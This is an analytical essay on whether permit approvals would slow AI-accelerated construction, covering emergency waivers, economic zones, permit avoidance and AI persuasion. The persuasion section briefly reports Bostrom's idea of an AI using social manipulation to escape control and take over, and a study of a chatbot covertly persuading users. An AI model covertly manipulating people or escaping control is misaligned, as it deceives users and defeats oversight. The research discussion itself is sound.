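Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when Germany depended heavily on Russian pipeline gas and had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas by ship. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany goes full steam ahead*, the economy minister, Robert Habeck, promised a law that would lower German permit standards to the European Union's minimum, so that permits would take weeks instead of months or years. An environmental group filed a complaint against the terminal planned at Wilhelmshaven, on the North Sea coast, but work continued.

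Energy Connects' *Germany launches first new floating LNG terminal in record time* reported that builders finished the pier and its connections in 194 days, helped by exceptional permits and the lack of an environmental impact assessment. The terminal officially opened on 17 December. DW's *Germany* (2022) puts the total at just under ten months, roughly the time since Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced plans for new terminals in February. That figure is fairer because the 194 days began when crews drove the first pile in May.

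The suspended rules explain only part of this speed. The most complicated equipment was on an existing ship that could turn LNG back into gas. That left the pier and 26 kilometers of pipeline to build, which took five months according to the German Federal Government's *Our country is capable of new beginnings at a rapid speed*. Permits weren't the only reason for the earlier delay either, because the demand for the terminal came with the war. The National's *Germany ready for winter with 'speedy' new gas terminal tapping global market* (2022) recounts that planners had identified the site in the 1970s and that the energy company Uniper shelved the idea in 2020 because of market conditions.

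The law firm Bird & Bird's *German LNG-Terminals* explains that Germany's Federal Administrative Court would reject parliament's finding of need for the terminals only if the finding was plainly unreasonable. The court also held that a stable gas supply does not in itself remove the public interest in the terminals. The law's exemption from environmental assessment doesn't cover gas pipelines or facilities on land.

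### A waiver of any law at the US border

The 2005 waiver for barriers on the US border is much broader. Congress let the secretary of homeland security set aside any legal requirement, including state and local ones, to build barriers quickly. In October 2007, a federal judge temporarily stopped work on a fence near the San Pedro River in Arizona because the environmental review seemed inadequate. Sixteen days later, the secretary waived the laws behind the lawsuit, and work resumed. The Supreme Court has declined several times to hear challenges to this power.

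Even so, some of the construction was slow. A waiver can remove the need for a permit, but it doesn't provide land, money or a finished design. The first waiver, in September 2005, allowed a fence near San Diego that California's coastal regulator had opposed. Crews had to fill a deep canyon there, and they didn't finish until 2009. In Texas, where much of the land along the border is private, the government still had to buy land from hundreds of owners or condemn it.

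### Fourteen days for a uranium mine

In April 2025, the Department of the Interior (2025) announced that it would finish environmental assessments for some energy and mineral projects in about 14 days, and environmental impact statements in about 28 days. The usual limits are one year for assessments and two years for impact statements. The department relied on President Trump's declaration of a national energy emergency.

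The Interior Department takes no public comments on an environmental assessment. For an environmental impact statement, it allows about 10 days of comment instead of the usual 45, according to E&E News' *Interior plan slashes environmental reviews to 1 month*. State and tribal historic preservation officers get seven days. For endangered species, an Interior bureau can notify the Fish and Wildlife Service that it is using emergency procedures and then decide on the project, which comes close to acting before the review.

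The first project to use the procedures was Velvet-Wood, a Utah uranium mine that last produced ore in 1984. The department approved it on 23 May 2025, 11 days after announcing the fast review (San Juan Record, *Velvet-Wood mine application approved*). But the owner, Anfield Energy, had submitted its plan a year earlier (World Nuclear News, *Utah uranium project fast-tracked under US emergency procedures*), and it still needed Utah's approval for the mine and for a pilot water treatment plant (KSJD, *Utah uranium mine is the first to receive fast tracked environmental*, 2025).

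On 7 October, 137 days after the federal approval, Anfield announced that Utah had approved construction, according to The Journal's *Utah greenlights uranium mine northeast of Monticello*. An ordinary federal review that began in May 2025 and took the full year would have ended about seven months after Utah's decision, so the emergency review saved at most seven months. It saved no time if an ordinary review would have finished by October.

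The mine had yet to produce any ore by the end of August 2026. Lacostales (2026) reports in *Anfield Energy Conducts First Velvet-Wood Underground Blast in Roughly Four Decades* that Anfield had just set off its first underground blast, after obtaining a separate federal permit for explosives. It still had to test its water treatment plant for 60 days and then pump out the flooded tunnels, which could take two to three months. The company was also seeking at least $50 million to reopen the mill that would process the ore, according to Tomesco (2026) in *SW US*.

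The Department of the Interior acknowledges that its procedures speed up only its own duties under three laws. Every other federal, state and local requirement still applies, so many projects will take longer than 28 days.

### Judges who ask whether the emergency is real

A group of states sued over the energy emergency in May 2025 and added the Interior Department to the case in January 2026. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, the states argue that agencies previously reserved emergency procedures for actual emergencies such as hurricanes and oil spills. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case, and that request is awaiting a ruling, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Energy Emergency Executive Order*.

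In a separate case, a federal appeals court has already rejected the government's claim of an emergency. In May 2025, just before a 64-year-old coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to stay open. On 11 September 2026, the court ruled unanimously that no emergency existed in the legal sense, and called the emergency power "a narrow, last-resort backstop." Mongabay's *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that keeping the plant open cost at least $135 million in 2025 alone.

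The government lost, but by then the plant had stayed open for more than 15 months, long enough for very fast machines to build a great deal. Courts can rule more quickly when they choose to. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later.

### What the hurry cost

Hanford's wartime operators processed fuel before much of its radioactive iodine had decayed. They released the iodine into the air without telling people downwind, who didn't learn of it until the 1980s. They also stored liquid waste in single-walled tanks, many of which later leaked. The Energy Department estimated in 2025 that the rest of the cleanup would cost at least $364 billion. Most of the waste dates from the Cold War, so wartime haste accounts for only part of that cost.

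These projects also harmed people who lived on or used the land. At Hanford, farmers had to move, and the Wanapum, a Native people, lost access to places where they had fished and spent the winter. Near the Pentagon, the government demolished Queen City, a Black neighborhood of about 900 people, to make room for roads. GAO reported in 2023 that contractors at the border had used explosives at a site sacred to the Tohono O'odham Nation, which ordinary consultation might have prevented.

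Emergency programs can also build too much. The lawyer Ziehm told Germany's parliament in *Stellungnahme RAin Dr Ziehm* that the government's own figures showed far more LNG capacity than the country needed. Some excess was reasonable insurance in 2022, when nobody knew how much gas Germany would have that winter. Excess capacity is harder to justify for terminals approved later. The law lets terminals import LNG until the end of 2043, according to the Polish research institute OSW.

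Emergency powers often last longer than the reason for them. In 1958, Congress created a permanent version of the 1941 contracting power for use in any national emergency. Homeland security secretaries under presidents of both parties have used the 2005 border waiver, most recently two decades after Congress passed it.

### Whether governments would lift the rules for AI

Many people who expect AI to transform the economy quickly think governments would not let permits stand in its way. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

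1. AI and robots make it possible to build power plants and factories very fast, and whoever does so gains enormous wealth or military strength.
2. Approvals then account for most of the remaining delay.
3. A country that keeps its slow approvals falls behind rivals that drop theirs.
4. Its leaders see this in time, and they value the gain more than whatever the rules protect.
5. They can lift the rules that cause the delay, and courts, states and towns don't stop them.
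6. Governments therefore lift the rules.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, provide the best support for the claims about gains and rivalry. They define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent in a year and consider whether regulation could prevent it. They argue that AI that could replace most human labor might raise output by several orders of magnitude, which would give governments strong reasons to remove restrictions. Fear of falling behind militarily would also make it hard for countries to agree to hold back. They expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which hasn't stopped nuclear weapons from spreading, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

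Erdil and Besiroglu also point to Britain, which once banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports to protect its industrial lead. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers often got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and Britain eventually gave up the policy. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion doesn't carry over neatly to permits, because they discuss rules on training and using AI. Those rules become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and people can copy programs in secret, but they can't build a power plant without its neighbors noticing. Erdil and Besiroglu also ask whether regulation could hold growth down for several decades. A permit system that delayed construction by three years wouldn't do that, but it could still decide which country built first.

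The weakest steps concern what leaders want and can do. Governments have often been slow to respond even to obvious military needs, such as the need for armored vehicles in Iraq. US emergency powers mostly suspend federal rules, while states and towns control many of the approvals that matter. Congress could override them, as it did for the border barrier, but its members would first have to agree.

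In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects more than technical progress does. They criticize the view that superintelligence would simply remove such obstacles, and they are just as critical of people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. In their example, when someone points out that AI may discover drugs quickly but clinical trials will still take years, Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster.

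This is more compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's view than it might seem, since growth could be slow for years while organizations adapt and still become explosive later. The disagreement is about how much would happen soon after governments lifted the rules. The Second World War gives some support to both sides. The United States built factories remarkably fast, but its weapons production didn't peak until late 1943, more than three years after the buildup began. Even with the government paying and few permits required, companies had to reorganize and train millions of people.

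### How US policy in 2025 and 2026 compares

A government that wants to win an AI race won't necessarily speed up every source of electricity it can, despite the rivalry and the large gains at stake. The Trump administration has described energy supply as a matter of national security and lifted rules for the sources it favors, but it left solar and wind out of its emergency procedures and suspended federal approvals for wind projects. A court struck down that suspension in December 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes*. In August 2026, a judge halted a separate Defense Department freeze on wind projects, as Law360's *Ore. Judge Says DOD Wind Project Blockage Was Unlawful* reported.

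Federal officials have also tried to help data centers, with mixed results. They approved the first data center on federal public land, near Boulder City, Nevada, by relying on an old review of a solar project planned there. On 1 September 2026, the Interior Department's own appeals board halted the project because the approval probably violated NEPA, according to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*. KGTV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) reported that the project was still facing legal scrutiny in December. A new review might have taken less time than this dispute.

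The strongest evidence for the argument is the 2026 permitting act, which passed with votes from both parties and permanently weakened several of the rules that delay construction. But the act took more than a year to negotiate, and many states and towns were restricting data centers at the same time. So far, US policy fits Kapoor and colleagues' expectations better than the prediction that governments would remove barriers to construction.

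That could change, because the first two steps of the argument don't hold yet. Machines can't build a power plant in three months, so lifting every rule today would help a country much less than it would if they could. A president who saw a rival country building that fast would face much stronger pressure to lift the rules, and might get from Congress in days what took 16 months in 2025 and 2026. Military bases and other federal land would probably benefit first, because the fewest other bodies have a say there.

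## Moving a project to where approval is quicker

A company that can't wait for its government to change the rules can build where the rules are already lighter. *Jurisdiction choice* means building in an existing state or country that approves projects faster. A company can also build in a *special economic zone*, where a state applies different, usually lighter or faster, rules to business. Unlike an emergency waiver, a zone is supposed to last for decades. *Trigger avoidance* means picking a site or design that doesn't need a particular permit. DC Blox did this in Virginia when it moved its data center to land that needed no rezoning.

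### Applying in several places at once

A company that doesn't know which place will be fastest can apply in several and build wherever it gets approval first. Suppose it applies at five sites, and the approval times are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 months. The chance that one site is still undecided after *t* months is e^(−t/30). The chance that all five are still undecided is

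(e^(−t/30))⁵ = e^(−t/6)

The wait for the first approval follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 6 months. The company only has to wait for the fastest approval, whereas a project that needs eight approvals at one site has to wait for the slowest.

Most of the gain comes from the first few extra sites. A second site cuts the average wait from 30 months to 15, while a fifth cuts it only from 7.5 to 6. Each application also costs money for land options, studies and lawyers. If each application costs $5 million and a month's delay costs $8 million, about the figure for the average disputed data center in the earlier example, adding sites is worthwhile up to the seventh.

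The model also assumes that nothing delays all five sites together. In practice, they may all be waiting for turbines from the same manufacturer. Opposition can spread too, because residents who defeat a project in one town show the next town how to do it. If *S* is the average delay that all sites share, *L* is the average local delay and *n* is the number of sites, then

average wait = S + L/n

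If 15 months of a 30-month wait are fixed and the other 15 are divided by the number of sites, five sites cut the wait to 18 months, and no number of sites can cut it below 15.

Parallel applications also create more work for agencies. If every company applied in five places, agencies would receive five times as many applications for the same number of plants. The average wait at each site would rise, which might cancel the gain. Grid operators had the same excess of applications when a place in the queue was cheap.

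For one company acting alone, the gain could still be large. In the invented project, 4 of the 24 months of approvals are fixed waiting. If the other 20 followed the model, five sites would cut approvals to 4 + 20/5 = 8 months. With design and construction ten times faster, the project would take 11.6 months instead of 27.6.

### Texas, Abu Dhabi and Johor

Developers often announce when they start building but seldom say when they first asked for permission, so the available figures for large data centers measure different things.

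| Place | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Start of construction in June 2024 to the opening of the first buildings in September 2025 | 15 months |
| Abu Dhabi | Announcement in May 2025 to the first 200 megawatts, planned for the third quarter of 2026 | 14–16 months |
| Johor, Malaysia | Grid connection under the utility's fast track for data centers | 12 months (target) |

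The Abilene site is the first in Stargate, a program to build giant data centers for OpenAI. Texas counties generally have no zoning power outside city limits, so a data center there needs no rezoning vote. But the 15 months don't include the early work at Abilene, where the landowner, Lancium, announced plans for a data center campus in 2021.

Stargate UAE is a similar project in the United Arab Emirates. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported that the developer, G42, expected to complete the full gigawatt in three years. In April 2026 the first 200 megawatts were still on schedule, according to AI in Arabia's *Stargate UAE Clears First Construction Milestone* (2026). Abu Dhabi's government doesn't face local referendums, yet the project's planned time is about the same as the actual time in Abilene. Physical work may be what limits speed in both places, though one project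 in each is weak evidence. If so, their different approval systems would affect completion times only once construction became much faster.

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed cautiously in 2022. Many developers went instead to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Malaysia's national utility then created a fast track meant to connect data centers in 12 months, down from three to four years. But in 2024, Johor's government set up a committee to vet data centers, which rejected nearly 30 percent of applications in its first months to protect water and power supplies.

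### What special economic zones have achieved

Shenzhen is the standard example of a successful zone. Leaders of Guangdong province proposed special zones in April 1979, and China's legislature approved the rules in August 1980. Foreign companies paid lower taxes and could lease land, and local officials could approve many investments without asking Beijing. The area's population has since grown from about 300,000 to about 18 million.

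Lighter rules can't explain all of this, because China also created a zone in Shantou under the same 1980 regulations, and Shantou's economy is now less than a tenth the size of Shenzhen's. Shenzhen bordered Hong Kong, which had capital, a major port and manufacturers looking for cheaper labor. Its zone also started at 327 square kilometers, compared with less than two for Shantou's.

Other zones attracted hardly any industry. Senegal opened one in Dakar in 1974, with tax exemptions and access to a good port. By 1990 it had only about a dozen working firms and roughly a thousand employees. Labor and electricity were expensive, and companies faced slow officials even inside the zone.

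Cross-country evidence suggests that Shenzhen's advantages also matter for zones elsewhere. *Towards economically dynamic Special Economic Zones in emerging countries* (Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong, 2019) estimated zones' growth from satellite measurements of light at night. It found that zones grew faster if they were large, close to big cities and in places that already had industry. Tax incentives and other features of the zone programs had no consistent relationship with growth. Zones also had trouble sustaining their growth and moving into more advanced industries.

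Light at night is a rough measure, and especially poor for this question because it doesn't show how long a company waited for a permit. A zone could approve factories in a week and still stay dark because nobody wanted to build there. VoxDev's *Special economic zones in Africa* describes similar variation between countries. Studies have found that China's zones created jobs and raised wages, while the evidence from India is mixed, partly because of trouble acquiring land.

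Creating a zone takes time too.

| Zone | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Proposal to national rules | 16 months |
| Johor–Singapore | Preliminary agreement to final agreement | 12 months |
| Honduras | Zone law to the opening of the first zone | Almost 7 years |

The Johor–Singapore zone covers more than 3,500 square kilometers, and its data centers can serve customers in Singapore. The two governments signed the final agreement in January 2025 but have yet to carry out much of it. A company building a single plant would rarely gain by waiting for a new zone, but a government that expected very fast construction could set one up in advance.

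### Próspera and the reversal in Honduras

Honduras offered investors much more than faster permits. Under a 2013 law, its zones could have their own taxes, security forces and arbitration system. According to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article highly critical of the zones, the Supreme Court struck down an earlier version of the law in October 2012. That December, Congress removed four of the judges responsible, and it passed the new version the next year.

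A US company applied to create the zone now called Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, on 29 December 2017. The national committee in charge certified it the same day, according to the *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) from ICSID, the World Bank's center for disputes between investors and governments. In 2021 the company signed an agreement meant to guarantee its legal terms for decades. The guarantee was supposed to last another ten years even if Honduras repealed the zone law.

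In April 2022, 52 months after the certification, a new government repealed the law. In September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the whole framework unconstitutional from the beginning, although it had upheld the same framework in 2014. The zone's administration, Próspera ZEDE, replies that the ruling can't apply retroactively and that a trade treaty guarantees its legal stability for 50 years. But *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) describes the zones as still legally void in September 2026.

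The company filed for arbitration in December 2022. Setting up the tribunal took 13 months, and getting a ruling on Honduras's first objection took another 13. In April 2026 the tribunal was still dealing with procedure. Reports of the claim's size range from $1.6 billion, in Mealey's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026), to $10.8 billion, in IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026). The company may win a large sum, but that wouldn't give it back the years of uncertainty.

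Honduras may change course again. It left ICSID in 2024, but a new president signed the convention again in March 2026, and Tercera Información reported a renewed push for the zones that October.

### Sites and designs that need no permit

In the United States, developers have recently avoided many federal wetland permits. A company that wants to fill a stream or wetland covered by the Clean Water Act needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that the law covers only those wetlands with a continuous surface connection to larger protected waters. Jenner & Block's *After Sackett* (2026) cites estimates that 17 to 90 million acres lost federal protection.

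*The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026) reports a POLITICO analysis of Army Corps documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026. The analysis found at least 26 data centers going up in streams and wetlands under streamlined permits, which the public often doesn't hear about. Dozens more were going up without any wetland permit. In Milam County, Texas, the developers of a Stargate site of more than 600 acres withdrew their application after EPA told regulators to read a court ruling even more narrowly.

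Nobody has measured how much time these projects saved. In 2002, the economists David Sunding and David Zilberman found that applicants spent an average of 788 days seeking a full wetland permit and 313 days seeking a streamlined one. Those figures are old and include time spent preparing the application. A company would save the full difference only if the permit were holding up the rest of the project, and it would still need state and local approvals.

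Avoiding the permit also avoids other steps that depend on it. If a project needs no other federal decision, NEPA doesn't apply, and the state loses its chance to refuse a water quality certification. States can pass their own wetland laws, but *Three years after Sackett, state wetland laws a mixed bag* (Willson, 2026) found that only a few have made up for the lost protection.

Companies can avoid some air permits in a similar way. The Clean Air Act's strictest construction permits apply only above certain emission thresholds. Law firms such as Crowell & Moring, in *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities*, advise data center developers to check these thresholds before building. A developer can often stay below them by accepting a binding limit on how many hours its generators run. It then needs only a simpler permit and usually avoids the year of air monitoring.

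Very fast design would make avoidance easier, since software could try thousands of layouts until one missed every protected wetland. That would often be good, because the wetland would survive. An Amazon spokesperson told Willson that the company tries to choose sites this way. But if the law no longer covers a wetland, a developer can fill it without a permit and save the same time.

Building without a permit is risky where the limits of federal wetland regulation are unclear. The Sacketts, an Idaho couple, began filling their lot without a permit in 2007. EPA ordered them to undo the work, and it took them 16 years to win their case. The limits are still changing. In March 2026 an Army official said the Corps was giving up wetland regulation, but Bloomberg Government's *Army Corps Wetlands Permitting Continues After Promise to Quit* (2026) found that it was still issuing permits a week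 later.

### What a faster place may lack

A place that approves quickly may lack a port that can handle heavy equipment, or enough electricity, water or skilled workers. Suppose one site takes 20 months to approve a factory and has everything else ready, while another approves it in 2 months but needs a port that takes 30 months to build. The factory would open sooner at the first site. If machines built the port ten times faster, it would take 3 months, and the factory would open much sooner at the second site. On-site power can already make up for a weak grid, and faster construction of other infrastructure would make remote sites with light rules more attractive than they are today.

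Moving a project to a country with quicker approval wouldn't remove controls imposed by other countries. Stargate UAE depends on American chips, and the US government didn't authorize their export to G42 until November 2025, six months after the project was announced. It worries that chips sent abroad could reach China. Companies also have to consider physical security. In January 2022, drones and missiles launched from Yemen killed three people in Abu Dhabi.

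Once a plant is built, the host can also raise taxes or tighten the rules, because the company can no longer threaten to go elsewhere and take the plant with it. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the *obsolescing bargain*. Some hosts change their minds even before construction, and the risk isn't confined to countries with weak courts. In King George County, Virginia, for example, a new board reopened Amazon's deal before construction. Faster construction would help a company if the plant paid for itself before the politics changed. A factory that needed two years rather than fifteen to recover its cost would have survived the reversal in Honduras financially.

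### People with less say

Critics object that a company that moves a project to where approval is quicker may be moving the harm to people less able to refuse it. Crawfish Rock, a fishing village of a few hundred people, lies beside Próspera. The villagers at first "thought it was just another hotel," according to Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation*.

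Avoiding the triggers for review can have the same effect within a rich country. Willson describes residents near Canton, Ohio, who learned of an Amazon-backed data center when construction equipment was already on the site. Months earlier, the Army Corps of Engineers had issued the only federal permit the project needed, without inviting comments.

Defenders of moving projects reply that the places hosting them benefit and are free to choose. Próspera's administration says its jobs let families earn a living without emigrating. Poor countries may reasonably accept more noise or pollution in exchange for income than rich ones would, and a rule that stopped them would also remove one way to catch up. Shenzhen's growth lifted millions out of poverty, though many of its early factories were dangerous and dirty.

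The reply is strongest when the people who bear the harm have some control over the decision. Johor's committee could reject data centers and often did. In Honduras, Congress chose the zones after removing judges who had ruled against them, and the people of Crawfish Rock had little say. The reply is weakest for the residents near Canton, because neither they nor their local government chose to give up the chance to comment.

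## Whether superhuman persuasion could shorten human decisions

A company that can't move its project or avoid the permits has to win people over. One hope for very capable AI is that it would do this well enough to save months of argument. For persuasion to speed up construction much, four things would have to be true:

1. AI systems become far more persuasive than people.
2. Disagreement causes much of the delay.
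3. The systems can reach the people who decide.
4. A decision takes effect soon after those people agree.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among six abilities that could help an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, explains that the system might use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wants. Bostrom calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, a standard far higher than beating a debating champion. The summary also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He suggests that a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse.

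In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, treats human decisions mainly as a limit on what AI can do. He lists "constraints from humans" among the things that would slow down even systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners. He expects such limits to be tight at first and AI to find ways around them over time, for instance by helping to create jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. He also observes that people usually end up adopting a new technology when they can choose for themselves, while technologies that get stuck, like nuclear power, tend to need a collective political decision. Most projects that wait for permits also need such a decision.

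### AI against champion debaters

AI systems can already out-persuade skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI model or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

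The debaters among the human persuaders included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and got about eight hours of paid preparation. The best performers in the skilled groups won up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
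| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true.

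This pattern makes it hard to extrapolate to a far more persuasive system. Tripling the number of claims added about 4 points. Tripling it again might add another 4, but the AI would then have to make more than 100 claims in one conversation. At the same number of words per claim, that is about 5,300 words, or 22 minutes of reading, and most people would stop before the end. A much more persuasive AI would need better arguments, a closer understanding of each person or a relationship that lasts for months, and these experiments tested none of those at a superhuman level.

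There are general reasons to expect some resistance to superhuman persuasion. *Risks from AI persuasion* mentions the evolutionary argument that humans who were easy for untrusted strangers to manipulate would have done badly, so no simple trick should work on everyone. Even so, according to the essay, AI could plausibly make short interactions dramatically more persuasive. *levels of superpersuasion* points out that prisoners generally can't talk their way out of prison. Permit officials are easier to persuade than guards, though, since their job is to approve applications that meet the rules.

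### From a changed opinion to a signed permit

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behavior. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by 21 pence.

The people who gave away part of a £1 bonus in the experiments risked almost nothing, while an official who approves a power plant may have to defend the permit in court, explain it to a supervisor and face the neighbors. The official can also consider only the reasons the law allows, and so may have to refuse a plant despite being convinced it is a good idea. In the experiments, nobody argued the other side, and the researchers paid people to take part.

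Changing people's opinions doesn't always change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects of AI conversations on political behavior. But Hackenburg and colleagues, discussing that earlier work, note that the conversations that changed opinions most weren't necessarily the ones that got people to act, and that dense information worked less well for prompting action.

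The effects also faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, a median of about ten months after most of the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Persuasion that wears off is less of a problem for a permit than it seems, because an official's later doubts don't undo the signature. It matters more when a town council votes several times over two years, or when voters can elect a new board to reopen the deal. A persuader would have to keep talking to them until the plant was finished. Very fast construction would help, because a plant built in 2.4 months instead of 24 leaves people less time to change their minds.

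### Getting people to listen

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments guarantee that participants receive the message. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two such experiments, with 19,145 participants in total, in which seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

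Outside experiments, few people start a conversation with an AI that is trying to persuade them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI's persuasive power in the US midterm elections and found hardly any. In one campaign that sent voters AI-written text messages, 1.7 percent replied, and only 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted, but this is weak evidence because advertisements aren't conversations and many other things affect an election.

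One way around the problem would be to build persuasion into a chatbot that people already use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group had a chatbot that secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

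| Treatment | Change in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, which may not have happened often. The effect could be larger in a local dispute, because a resident worried about a data center next door might ask the chatbot about it every day. But people who care that much are probably harder to convince.

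The effect of persuasion on a vote depends heavily on how many people it reaches, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 60 percent of a town's 10,000 voters oppose a data center and 40 percent support it. That level of opposition is about the same as the national share of people who feel uncomfortable having one nearby. If every voter had the open conversation and opposition fell by 21 points, the town would be 61 to 39 in favor. If only 1.7 percent replied, the same shift among them would gain the developer about 36 votes.

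Officials are in some respects easier to reach than voters, because they have to read the application, and a company can make it as clear and convincing as it can. But in formal hearings, the Administrative Procedure Act bars interested parties from privately discussing the merits with the officials who decide, and judges follow similar rules. If an AI system wrote a very persuasive brief to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, opponents could read it and respond.

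AI does have one large advantage over human negotiators, which is that it can hold many conversations at once. If a developer wanted to talk with each of 2,000 households for an hour, five employees would need ten weeks of full-time work. Software could hold all the conversations in one evening, if the households agreed to them.

### How many months agreement would save

Even perfect persuasion can remove only the delays that come from disagreement. In the invented project, the 24 months of approvals consist of 8 months of analysis, 6 of queueing, 4 of fixed waiting and 6 of dispute. Each row of the table adds a change to the changes in the rows above it.

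| Change | Months from start to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Design and construction ten times faster | 27.6 |
| Everyone agrees immediately | 21.6 |
| Analysis ten times faster | 14.4 |
| No queues | 8.4 |
| No fixed waiting periods | 4.4 |

Immediate agreement makes the fast project about 1.3 times as fast. Adding fast analysis brings that to 1.9 times. Of the remaining 14.4 months, 10 are queues and legal minimums, which don't get shorter even if everyone involved agrees to the plant.

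The estimate of 6 months for disputes could be too low for a controversial project. SunZia, the power line across New Mexico and Arizona, lost years to refusals and rerouting. Disagreement also lengthens the other parts of the wait, since agencies write extra chapters of analysis because they expect lawsuits. If a quarter of the invented project's analysis were written for this reason, immediate agreement would save 8 months instead of 6, provided the agency trusted the agreement enough to leave those chapters out. But many projects meet no serious opposition, and persuasion would save them almost no time.

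The last two rows also depend on people's choices. A legislature could shorten the waiting periods and pay for more staff, so a persuader who convinced lawmakers could in principle bring the total close to 4.4 months. But the 2026 permitting act took about 16 months to negotiate. If a company began lobbying for a similar law the day it started the project, it would finish the 14.4-month version before the law passed. Later projects would still benefit, and Congress can act within days when its members agree. For governments that expect very fast construction, persuasion would probably do the most good if aimed at lawmakers.

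Agreement also takes time to become a legal decision. In California, for example, a city council generally can't act on an item at a regular meeting unless it posted the item at least 72 hours before. Zoning hearings usually need longer notice. These steps take days or weeks, which is little in a 27.6-month project but would be a noticeable part of a 4.4-month one.

### One official, a majority or everyone

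The number of people who have to agree makes a large difference. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 percent of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI model. Human persuaders converted 24 to 34 percent, depending on the group. If the same rates applied to people with power over a real project, and each person decided independently, which are very generous assumptions, the AI's chance of converting every opponent would fall by more than half with each additional opponent.

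| Who has to change their mind | Chance if AI converts 48% | Chance if a human converts 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 48% | 30% |
| Two of the six opponents on a nine-member council | 87% | 58% |
| All six opponents who each hold a veto | 1.2% | 0.07% |

AI does best with the council because it needs to convince only two of the six opponents. When everyone has a veto, being much more persuasive than a human barely helps. To have a 90 percent chance of convincing all six, the AI would need a 98.3 percent chance of convincing each one.

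Real council members don't decide independently. They talk to each other, and once two have switched, others may follow or organize against them. Veto holders can influence each other too, so the 1.2 percent is too low. Still, the ranking is likely to hold, and it suggests changing who has to agree as well as trying to convince them. Eminent domain, for example, replaces the consent of hundreds of landowners with a decision by one government body.

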